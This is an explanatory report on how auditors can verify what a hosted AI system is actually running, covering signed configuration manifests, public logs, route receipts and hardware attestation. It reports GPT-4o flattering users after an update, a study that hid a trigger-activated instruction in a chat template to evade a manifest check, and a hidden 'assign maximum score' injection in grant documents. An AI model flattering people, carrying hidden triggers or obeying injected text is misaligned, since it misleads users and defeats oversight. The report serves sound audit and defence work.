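# Verifying what a deployed AI system is running: signed configurations, reference outputs and auditor access

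## What a deployed AI system consists of and how it can change

A large language model is a program that continues text. In training, a company adjusts billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, until the program predicts the next piece of text well. Most people never handle the weights of the models they use. They type into a chat window, or their software sends requests over an API (application programming interface, a way for programs to exchange data), and the company runs the model on machines it owns or rents.

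After a model is trained, the company still controls much of what users read at inference time, when the model answers requests. Without changing the product's name, the company can rewrite the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, store the weights at lower numerical precision, bias the model's choice of words or send some customers to another model.

A deployed AI system's configuration includes everything that shapes its answers. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, include the weights, hidden instructions, search components, filters, settings, serving code, hardware and routing. They contrast hosted models with ordinary software, where a security finding applies to a numbered version or to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. A hosted model has only a public name, which refers to whatever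 configuration the provider is running at that moment.

### One request, from arrival to answer

When a user asks an assistant which running shoes to buy, the question first reaches a router, software that picks the server, and sometimes the model, that will handle it. The choice can depend on the request's length, server load, the user's region or subscription, or whether the company is testing a new version on a small share of customers.

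The serving software then places the system prompt before the question. This prompt contains the provider's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. The software may also add retrieved material, such as web pages or product listings that a search component has fetched. A retrieved page can change the answer even when the provider has changed nothing.

A tokenizer splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the forward pass, the model converts the tokens into long lists of numbers, called activations, and multiplies them by the weights in each layer. Engineers can add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations of one layer. This shifts the output towards the property the vector encodes, such as a friendlier tone, without changing the weights file.

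The forward pass ends with one score, a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software can change these scores before the system picks a token. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the adjustment as

z′ = z + λs

where z is the model's own score for a token, s is a score from some outside rule and λ sets the strength of the intervention. The system turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

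P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The lower it is, the more probability goes to the tokens with the highest scores. At temperature 0 the system always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy sampling.

At any other temperature, the system picks tokens partly at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern serving software adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. A generator produces the random numbers from a seed, so the same seed and the same logits always yield the same token. The system appends that token to the text and runs the forward pass again for the next one.

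Some services return logprobs along with the text, usually for the few most likely tokens at each position. A logprob is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token at temperature 1.

The system also filters draft answers, and often requests. A separate classifier scores each one for signs of misuse, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold.

### Why identical requests can give different answers

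Random sampling explains most of the variation that users notice. Some variation remains even at temperature 0, which removes the random sampling, because chips store numbers to limited precision and round after each addition. The order of the additions therefore affects the result. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1.

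*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines, explains why the order of additions varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its additions differently for large and small batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so one user's answer depends slightly on the traffic at the time. The variation is commonly attributed to thousands of processor cores working in parallel and finishing in an unpredictable order, but He and colleagues found that a graphics chip gave the same result to the last bit when it repeatedly multiplied the same matrices.

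The team then measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". A rounding error changes which token is chosen only when two tokens have nearly equal scores, but the chosen token becomes part of the input for everything after it.

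When the team rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of operations, all 1,000 runs produced identical output. But a test workload that took 26 seconds on standard software took 42 seconds on the faster of their two deterministic versions. The fix also assumes that every run uses the same kind of chip and the same software. Karvonen and colleagues list other sources of numerical noise in real services, including differences in chip models and driver versions. Some models also send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and the choice can depend on other users' text being processed at the same time.

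Logprobs vary in the same way. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, and the returned logprobs fluctuated around steady averages. Two different answers to the same question therefore don't show that a provider has changed anything. An auditor has to measure how much the outputs vary while the configuration stays the same, and look for a shift larger than that.

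### Six example changes

The changes below differ in where they act and how visible they are, and together they affect most of the steps a request passes through.

| Change | What the provider does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model needs about a quarter of the memory | Forward pass |
| Edited hidden prompt | Adds, deletes or rewrites a sentence in the system prompt | Input to the model |
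| Steering vector | Adds a fixed vector to the activations of one layer | Forward pass |
| Brand bonus | Raises the logits of the tokens that spell one brand's name | Between forward pass and sampling |
| Looser misuse filter | Raises the score at which the filter blocks a request or an answer | Filters |
| Smaller model for some users | Sends part of the traffic to a cheaper model under the same name | Routing |

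At temperature 1, adding a brand bonus of 1 to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by e, or about 2.7. A shoe brand that would have come up in 20% of answers now comes up in about 40%, and its competitors still appear often enough that no single answer looks odd. Camargo points out that a system prompt takes up space in the model's input and can leak, whereas adjustments to activations or logits add no text to the input. A looser filter affects only requests near the threshold, so ordinary conversations don't change. An auditor with one account might never encounter the smaller model.

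None of this is evidence that a provider does these things. Camargo says his numbers for commercial steering are illustrative, and the nearest production precedent he offers is watermarking, in which a provider shifts token probabilities in a secret pattern so that it can later recognise its own text. For compressed weights, there is suspicion and some suggestive measurements. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi K2 model, of outside companies that serve it. Some of these companies matched the reference only 61–72% on coarse statistics of how the model calls external tools, which shows that quality varied but not why.

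### Changes on record

Changes to the system prompt are the best documented. Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also replies to posts on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which X users received replies under a modified system prompt; xAI blamed employees for two and a faulty update for the other. The earliest came in February and involved brief censorship of certain sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a since-deleted post, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation.

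On 14 May Grok began to insert remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue on white farmers. Users noticed because the remarks were visible in the replies. 404 Media reported that the behaviour lasted a few hours, while Fortune (2025) wrote that users had seen it over several days. On 15 May xAI announced, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. xAI promised stricter review and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and began to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

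The July incident tested that promise. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update brought a set of old instructions back into Grok's prompt, according to posts by the Grok team that Engadget quoted. The team wrote that it observed undesired responses the next morning, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the chatbot was using that name by that day. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. KEYT lists the instructions that xAI later blamed, including "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

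Willison looked for that sentence in the GitHub history of the prompts and did not find it. Before xAI gave its explanation, he had read the published prompt and made a reasonable guess at which lines were responsible, but xAI identified different ones. The published version was not the one in use. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company what checks it had actually introduced after May.

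OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in an update rolled out on 24–25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this to a combination of training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

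By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI edited the system prompt late that night to reduce it, then began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Two parts of the configuration had changed within a week while the name stayed the same. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the difference to be subtle.

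Anthropic took far longer over three faults in the servers that run its Claude models, and nobody there had meant to change the model's behaviour at all. The account in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is unusually detailed:

- A routing error from 5 August sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it caught 16% of requests. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go astray.
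- A misconfiguration on 25 August raised the probability of tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. Anthropic reversed it on 2 September.
- New sampling code of the same week exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip. The system sometimes dropped the likeliest token altogether. Engineers withdrew the code for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

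Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic at first could not distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints and opened an investigation only at the end of the month. It fixed the routing logic on 4 September, thirty days after the error began, but the fix did not reach every cloud platform until the 18th. The company's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms varied between platforms. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes.

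Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. That may well be true, but users could not check it. The same problem arose in 2026, when Anthropic published another postmortem after complaints about Claude Code. The postmortem described a caching bug among other problems, and the company reversed one of the changes on 20 April. InfoQ (2026) reported that some programmers praised the openness, while one doubted Anthropic's stated reason for trimming the stored context of idle sessions. Anthropic said the aim was faster responses, but the commenter suspected it was lower costs.

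In these cases, the more glaring the symptom, the sooner the remedy came: hours for a chatbot that praised Hitler, days for flattery, and weeks for occasional bad code. Each of the 2025 cases was discovered because people noticed odd text, not because anyone checked the running configuration against an approved one. The known cases are therefore skewed towards conspicuous changes and give little indication of how often providers make less noticeable ones.

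### Who looks, and with what access

An external auditor is a person or organisation, independent of the provider, that examines a system for someone who will rely on the findings, such as a regulator or customer. How much the auditor can find out depends on their access to the system.

With black-box access, the auditor can send requests and read the answers but cannot see the system's internals. Small faults are hard to catch this way. If Anthropic's routing error had affected requests independently at its initial rate of 0.8%, an auditor who sent 100 requests would have had about a 55% chance of encountering it at least once. The auditor would then have had to recognise a slightly worse answer as a fault.

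Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed response metadata they could find from a provider, the `system_fingerprint` value that OpenAI returns with some responses. This value is supposed to identify the configuration that produced the response. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent identical requests to six OpenAI model names, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, and collected 69,600 values. The most stable name, a dated snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the undated gpt-4.1 returned 223. No single fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses from any name. OpenAI has not published exactly what the field covers and now marks it as deprecated, so a new value does not necessarily mean that the answers changed. It does mean that a date in a model's name doesn't guarantee a fixed configuration.

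Logprobs give the auditor more information, because each answer then includes several precise numbers as well as a word. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, return logprobs on request. All of xAI's models on OpenRouter did.

An auditor with access to internals can inspect the weights, activations, prompts, routing rules and serving code directly, and could find a steering vector or a brand bonus in the serving code. Access to documents and staff adds change logs, incident reports and engineers who can explain why they made a change. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers had access to the internals but were still slow to find the cause of complaints, in part because they could not easily link them to particular recent changes. A good change log, or a signed manifest of the configuration's parts,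 would help an outsider make that link.

Whatever access auditors have, an audit of a deployed system must establish whether the system now running is the one that was assessed. Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim "unbound" when later parties cannot recover the configuration it described, even though the claim may be true of that configuration. They give the example of reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and US state attorneys general demanded corrections, yet it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed as the remedy.

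If the system has changed, the audit also has to establish what changed. The system's answers alone are often not enough to show this, because different mechanisms can produce the same text. In the GPT-4o case, for example, Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden prompt before and after the rollback and found changes in wording that could explain the flattery. OpenAI attributed the flattery to training. Its staff had also edited the prompt on the Sunday night, so the two prompts would have differed whatever had caused the flattery.

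## Declaring the configuration: manifests, signatures and change logs

An auditor can tell whether a system has changed since an audit only by comparing it with a record of its configuration on that day. Outsiders can infer parts of the configuration from the system's answers, but only the provider's engineers can see all of it. Several researchers therefore want providers to record the configuration, sign the record and publish some trace of every change.

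### Binding a claim to a configuration

Ristea and Mavroudis define when a safety claim stays attached to the system it describes. The claim names the system by an identifier i, such as a model name. People rely on the claim in some context C, meaning a range of dates, countries and types of account. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that someone reaches by using the identifier on occasion c. The identifier is stable over the context if

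r(i; c) = s for every c in C

where s is one and the same configuration. A claim is bound if its identifier leads to a configuration and is stable over the whole context in which people will use the claim.

Suppose an auditor reports in March that an imaginary assistant called Harbour refuses 98% of requests for help with forging prescriptions, and a school relies on the report in June. If the provider loosened a filter in April, the name "Harbour" now refers to a different configuration. The 98% figure may still be correct for the March system, but the school has no way to access that system or to find out that it has been replaced.

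In Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, a branch name such as "main" moves to each new version. A tag such as "release 2" is meant to stay on one version, although people can move or delete it. A commit hash always identifies the same version because Git computes it from the content. An undated model name works like a branch name, and a dated one works at best like a tag.

Whether a finding is bound to a specific configuration matters when someone tries to reuse it. If a researcher can't reproduce a published refusal rate that is bound, either the original result was wrong or the two methods differ. If the rate is unbound, the researcher also can't rule out that the system has changed. A regulator who certified a model before its release can't rule this out either, and has to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later answer as coming from an uncertified system.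 Customers who use an open-weight model through an outside host have a similar problem, because an evaluation of the developer's own service may not apply to the host's.

### A sample manifest

A manifest is a structured list of a configuration's parts, with a hash or version for each. Camargo suggests one with six hashes, covering the weights, system prompt, retrieval, activation steering, score adjustments and sampler. He separately describes a signed record that includes the serving code and the time. The manifest below for Harbour combines the two and adds the tokenizer and its template, the filters and the routing. The hashes are invented and shortened.

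| Field | Entry in Harbour's manifest | A change that would alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4f1a09, computed from the files the servers load; 16-bit precision | Switching to 4-bit weights |
| Tokenizer and chat template | 88c2d7 | Slipping an instruction into the template |
| System prompt | b03e51 | Editing one sentence |
| Retrieval | 61fd2a for the search settings; index of 30 September 2026 | Favouring one shop's listings |
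| Steering | None | Adding a vector for a friendlier tone |
| Score policy | 0c97be, a watermark rule | Adding a brand bonus |
| Sampler | Default temperature 0.7; callers may choose 0 to 2 | Raising the default |
| Filters | a41d60 for the classifier; blocks at a score of 0.80 | Blocking only at 0.90 |
| Serving code | e27f13 | Updating a software library |
| Time | From 09:00 UTC on 1 October 2026; replaces manifest 35ca8e | Issuing any new manifest |
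| Routing | In a separate signed list: this manifest for 95% of traffic, 7d20b4 for 5% | Sending more users to a smaller model |

The weights entry depends on which file the provider hashes. If Harbour's provider hashed the file produced by training, the entry would stay the same when the servers switched to 4-bit weights. Companies often compress a model or rewrite parts of the system in another programming language before deployment, so *FALC* (2026), a framework for forensic investigations of AI systems, recommends that investigators obtain the compressed version both before and after its transfer to the production server.

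A provider that signs "None" beside steering and then adds a steering vector has made a false statement, whereas leaving the line out makes no claim about steering. The sampler entry can give only defaults and limits, because callers choose some settings themselves. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, callers can set the temperature and raise or lower the logit of any token by up to 100.

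Routing needs its own document because the routing list has to contain the hash of each live manifest, and a manifest can't include a list that contains the manifest's own hash.

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, built a manifest of this type and tested it on open-weight models. It had six parts: model, prompt, tools, retrieval, runtime software and post-processing. When they altered the system prompt of a Qwen2.5-7B deployment, the prompt's hash changed from c23ca1 to f957c9 and the other five hashes stayed the same, so a reader could see which part had changed. In the main study, the mismatch appeared on only the altered part every time.

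The manifest did not detect changes to parts it left out. When the team raised the sampling temperature, which the manifest did not cover, from 0 to 0.7, a third of the outputs changed while every hash matched. Inserting an instruction through the chat template, the fixed text that wraps each message before the model reads it, changed 77.5% of outputs and also went undetected. The team then hid an instruction in the template that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. The system made the same decisions as the clean version on ordinary tasks, but 86.2% of its outputs were harmful on 58 requests that contained the trigger, and the manifest still matched.

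Hashing the template closes that gap, and Su and colleagues advise evaluators to state which components they have hashed. The experiments used small models and synthetic tasks, and did not include an adversary who forged the manifest itself. These limits don't affect the point about coverage, because changing a file that was left out of the hash can't change the hash.

### What hashes, signatures and public logs prove

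SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into 64 characters. For the word "hello" the result begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same result. If an auditor's copy of a system prompt has the same hash as the one in the manifest, it is therefore identical to the text that was hashed for the manifest. The auditor cannot tell from the hash who computed it or when.

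The provider signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which the provider publishes. If someone alters a character of the manifest, the check fails. A valid signature thus proves that the provider signed exactly this text, provided that the private key has not been stolen. It does not prove when the provider signed, because the date is only part of the text, and a provider could sign a manifest in October and date it March.

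An append-only public log can show that a manifest existed by a given date. The log's operator, preferably not the provider, hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, remains. The operator signs and publishes the root at regular intervals. To prove that Harbour's manifest is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes needed to calculate the root from that entry, and anyone can check that the result matches the published root. For a log with a million entries, this takes 20 hashes. A similar short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unaltered and in the same order. Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

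When manifests are recorded in an append-only log with published root hashes, a provider can't backdate or quietly delete one after an incident. A dishonest log operator could still show one log to the auditor and another to the public, so independent parties have to collect the published roots and compare them.

A signed and logged manifest can still be false. The signature shows who made the claim, and the log shows that it was made by a certain time. A provider can hash one prompt, sign and publish the result, and run a different one. Proof of what the servers are running has to come from another source, such as the hardware.

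In the Grok incident of July 2025, the live prompt differed from the published one. If the deployment software had automatically generated a signed manifest from the live files, the prompt's hash would have changed at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and an alert could have gone out hours before staff noticed the replies. If the company had been deliberately deceiving the public, a manifest would have helped only after xAI disclosed the full prompt, when an auditor could have hashed it and searched the log. If the hash was missing, the auditor would have had proof that the company had signed a false declaration.

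### Prompts that change with every request

Harbour's manifest has one hash for the system prompt, but many services build a new prompt for each request. They may insert the date, the user's location, notes from earlier conversations and search results. The provider can't hash that text in advance, but it can hash the template and the code that fills it in, and then, for each request, store a hash of the complete text the model received.

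*A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, which creates an entry each time someone runs a model. Each entry records the model version, server, time and inputs (including prompts and instructions for language models), along with any edits to the model at the time of use. The project reports four clinical deployments, in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. An applicant might hide an instruction such as "assign maximum score" in white text on a white page, so the agency has to clean each document before the model reads it. But the agency could also use this step to remove a passage that would have earned the applicant points. Bicakci's signed record therefore contains hashes of the original file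 and the cleaned text, along with the model, the scoring rubric, the time and the output. A separate report lists anything suspicious found during cleaning. On appeal, an auditor can check that the file was the one the applicant submitted and compare it with what the model read.

Retrieved web pages are harder to declare because a provider can number the snapshots of its own search index but doesn't control the open web, where a page may change before an auditor looks at it. The only dependable method is to store the fetched text, or at least its hash, with the request. Storing the text costs money and may mean keeping personal data. Storing only the hash costs almost nothing, but the hash is useful only if someone else has kept a copy of the page.

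### Rollouts and experiments

Providers rarely switch all users to a new configuration at once. They try it on a small share of traffic, and they run A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, so several manifests are in force at the same time. Ten independent on-or-off experiments produce 1,024 possible configurations, so a provider that runs many tests would do better to sign each experiment as a component, with its traffic share and dates, than to sign every combination.

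*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that a deployment record state where and when a version went live, which user groups or regions received it, who decided to deploy it, and who has authority to change it or roll it back. An auditor can use these facts to work out whether a disputed answer came from a pilot or from the full release.

A list of rules does not show which rule applied to a given request. When Anthropic's servers misrouted 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 in August 2025, a declaration of the intended routing would have been wrong for those requests. Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, proposes that each answer come with a "route receipt", a short record of the path the request took. The receipt must include the time, any fallback to another route, any safety intervention, the region and anything the provider has redacted.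 It can also include the model the customer requested and the one that answered. With such receipts, Anthropic's engineers could have sorted the complaints by route, which might have exposed the fault sooner.

Schmalbach also surveyed the public documentation of eight platforms and serving programs as of 29 April 2026. All eight documented parts of a receipt, but none documented a portable record of the whole route for each answer. OpenAI reports the service tier that handled a request, even when it has downgraded a customer who asked for priority. Amazon Bedrock returns the name of the model its automatic router picked, and OpenRouter does the same after a fallback.

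### Keeping the contents secret

Providers have reasons to keep parts of a configuration private. Publishing a misuse filter helps people evade it, and Bicakci's grant agency wants to hide its rubric so that applicants don't tailor their applications to the model. Camargo proposes publishing the hashes and showing the contents only to authorised auditors, who can hash what the provider shows them and compare the result with the published hashes.

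A plain hash does not hide a short text well. Suppose the score policy is a file with one brand name and a bonus between 0 and 10, to one decimal place. Each brand has only 101 possible files, so a competitor who guessed the format could hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. The standard remedy is to append a long random number to the file before hashing it and to give that number only to the auditor. The provider should keep the same number until the file changes. If it drew a new one for every manifest, every hash would change each time, and outsiders could no longer see which parts of the configuration had changed.

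Even if a change log hides the contents of each change, it shows when the changes happened. A competitor could learn from the log that Harbour's filters changed four times in a week, and might guess why. The provider can reveal less by publishing one combined hash for the whole manifest and showing the separate lines to auditors, but then the public learns only that something changed.

The provider also has to keep the files. If it deletes the March weights, the March hash can still show that another file differs from them, but nobody can run the March system again. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for AI agents in financial institutions, says banks typically keep this kind of record for seven years. Nobody has shown that AI companies would keep every retired configuration for that long.

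### Which changes count

Any edit to a configuration changes its hash, even if the system's answers stay the same. Su and colleagues paraphrased a system prompt and, in a separate run, installed a minor update to a software library. Both changes broke the match with the manifest, but neither changed the outcome of any of the 120 test tasks. They advise having a person review a mismatch rather than treating it as a sign of harm.

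Providers can avoid some false alarms by putting files into a standard form before hashing, with the fields in a fixed order and stray spaces removed. Someone still has to decide which changes are material. Ristea and Mavroudis make this judgement part of their definition, under which an identifier fails when it leads to "materially different" configurations, and a part belongs to the configuration if it may affect the behaviour under evaluation. Materiality thus depends on the claim, so a new filter threshold matters a great deal to a finding about refusals but hardly at all to one about arithmetic.

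*Recursive Governance* proposes the strictest rule, under which every edit to an agent's system prompt counts as a change of model and must be revalidated. At each call, the system compares the running prompt's hash with the registered one and suspends the agent if they differ. A bank with a few dozen agents could probably manage this, but a consumer chatbot whose prompt changes every few days would keep stopping, and reviewers would soon be tempted to approve edits without reading them.

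*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recommends that companies record only the runtime settings that materially shape behaviour. This keeps the record short, but the provider has to decide which settings are material before it knows their effects. The 2025 cases suggest that providers judge this badly. OpenAI expected the update that made GPT-4o flatter users to be subtle, and Anthropic regarded the load-balancing change that worsened its misrouting as routine.

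It is better to log every change and judge separately whether it is material. A log entry takes up only a few hundred bytes, so there is little reason to leave any change out. The provider can then label each change as material or immaterial, give a reason and sign the label. An auditor can sample the changes labelled immaterial and test whether behaviour stayed the same. Laws and contracts should determine separately which changes the provider must report to a regulator or customer.

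### Identifiers that providers already issue

None of the providers described so far publishes a full manifest. The closest thing to one that OpenAI attaches to individual answers is the `system_fingerprint` field, which Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 times over two months. They sent every request from one account and one internet address, so any difference between values came from OpenAI's side.

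| Model name | Distinct values | Share of the commonest value |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o, snapshot of 13 May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o, snapshot of 20 November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o, snapshot of 6 August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o, undated | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1, snapshot of 14 April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1, undated | 223 | 7.2% |

An auditor who noted the value on the day of an audit would seldom see it again. The chance that two readings picked at random agree is Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of readings with value i. This can't exceed the largest share, so it is at most 7.2% for the undated gpt-4.1 and at most 18.8% even for the steadiest model name.

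The field was informative on one point, which snapshot the undated name gpt-4o referred to. That name and the August 2024 snapshot shared 121 values, 94% of the snapshot's total. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which said the undated name pointed to that snapshot at the time. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no values with any other name.

The variation is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not document what goes into the value. On its reference page, OpenAI says only that the fingerprint "represents the backend configuration that the model runs with", and that callers can use it to notice changes that might affect determinism. If each value stood for a real difference in behaviour, gpt-4.1 would have had 223 versions in two months, which seems unlikely. The field more probably includes details such as the software build or the group of servers, though nobody outside OpenAI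 can confirm that. A repeated value does not prove that the model behaves the same, either. OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting that went with the field.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, documents its equivalent much better. According to vLLM's *fingerprint*, a page of its reference manual, the default value combines the program's version, the way it splits the model across chips, and the first eight characters of a hash that covers the model's identity and compression settings, among other things. An outsider could in principle recompute it. But the program creates the value when the server starts, so it can't reflect a prompt that changes later. The operator can also replace it with any text or switch it off.

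Dated snapshots are the most common voluntary disclosure. OpenAI documents its snapshots as fixed versions, but customers can't check what else in the configuration has changed under the same dated name. Schmalbach reports that Google's "stable" names usually don't change, while Google moves its "latest" names to each new release after giving notice. xAI publishes its prompts, though the July incident exposed a weakness in this practice. Several companies publish changelogs or accounts of faults after they occur.

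Where a provider keeps no history, auditors sometimes rebuild one from archived web pages. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) starts its procedure by looking up archived copies of a model's listing on the platform that offers it, from the launch onwards. In one case the preview version had a context window (maximum input length) of 1,048,576 tokens, and the production version had 1,310,720. Testers who checked the preview against the current figures would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The method works only if someone archived the page, and it recovers only what the provider advertised.

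Cryptographic signing is most developed for model files that people download. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing these files, built by engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The format, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains, lists the hash of every file in a model, such as weights, tokenizer and settings, and puts one signature over the list. To check a model, a user gives the tool the files, the signature and the identity of the expected signer (Sigstore, *Taming the Wild West of ML*). NVIDIA reports signing each version of its models in this format.

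An auditor can use these signatures to confirm that a downloaded copy of an open-weight model is the developer's own, but they do not show which files a hosted service has loaded. Sharif similarly objects, in a draft specification submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that the signatures protect stored files but not the model's outputs. The draft adds that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a particular model version and its training data. The closest equivalent to a public manifest for a hosted model may be Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure. According to Bicakci, it publishes a policy specifying the approved versions of the model, the runtime software and the system prompt, which outsiders can check against reports from the hardware.

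## Hardware attestation: showing which configuration is running

A signed manifest records what a provider says it is running. To find out what a server has actually loaded, an auditor needs evidence that the provider's staff cannot edit. Some recent processors can produce this evidence. They can run a program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the chip encrypts, so that the machine's operating system and administrators can't read or alter what happens there. The chip can also sign a report, called a hardware attestation, on the code that started inside the TEE.

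The first TEEs protected one small program at a time. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a second generation, including Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, that protects a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). This leaves more room for a language model. Customers mostly use this protection to hide their data from the company that runs the machine. An auditor can use the same hardware to learn which code the machine is running.

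### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation is the procedure for checking such a report from a distance. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, uses the standard names for the parties. The attester is the machine that has to prove something about itself, the verifier checks the proof, and the relying party decides whether to trust the machine. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a server is running the manifest that Harbour's provider signed on 1 October.

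1. At launch, the chip hashes the first component it loads, and each component hashes the next one before starting it. The hashes form a chain, Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ), where cᵢ is the hash of component i, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. The last value, M, is the measurement. Changing one byte of the serving program gives a different M, and so does loading the same parts in another order.
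2. The auditor sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip returns a report, which Bicakci writes as A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ time), signed with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The nonce stops the provider from replaying a report that it saved on a day when it was running the right code.
3. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate, that M matches the value in the approved manifest, and that the nonce is the one the auditor sent.
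4. A program inside the environment generates a pair of keys and has the chip include the public key in the report. The private key never leaves the environment. Anything signed with it must therefore come from the environment that the report describes.

The weights are usually loaded after launch because they are too large for the starting image. Schnabl and colleagues found that Nitro Enclaves have no persistent storage and need a multiple of the image's size in memory, so their system sends the weights in later. The code inside the enclave hashes the weights when they arrive and stops if the hash is wrong. The auditor can rely on this check only because the chip has already measured the code that performs it.

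The auditor also has to know which program M identifies. If nobody outside the company can connect the measurement to readable source code, a matching measurement shows only that the server is running the same program as before. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the enclave's starting image and the instructions for building it, so that anyone can rebuild the program and compute the same hash.

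### Joining the processor and the graphics chip

The report described above comes from the central processor (CPU), but large models run mainly on graphics chips (GPUs). NVIDIA has built a confidential mode into its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Blackwell GPU contains a private signing key, fused into the silicon at the factory, that software cannot read.

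According to *EnclaveX*, a Hopper GPU's attestation report shows that NVIDIA made the GPU and that it is running in confidential mode. The report does not identify the model or the system prompt, so the CPU side has to measure them. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the protected virtual machine and the GPU encrypt all traffic between them, and that GPUs sharing the work encrypt the links among themselves. The GPU releases the keys for this traffic only after the attestation succeeds.

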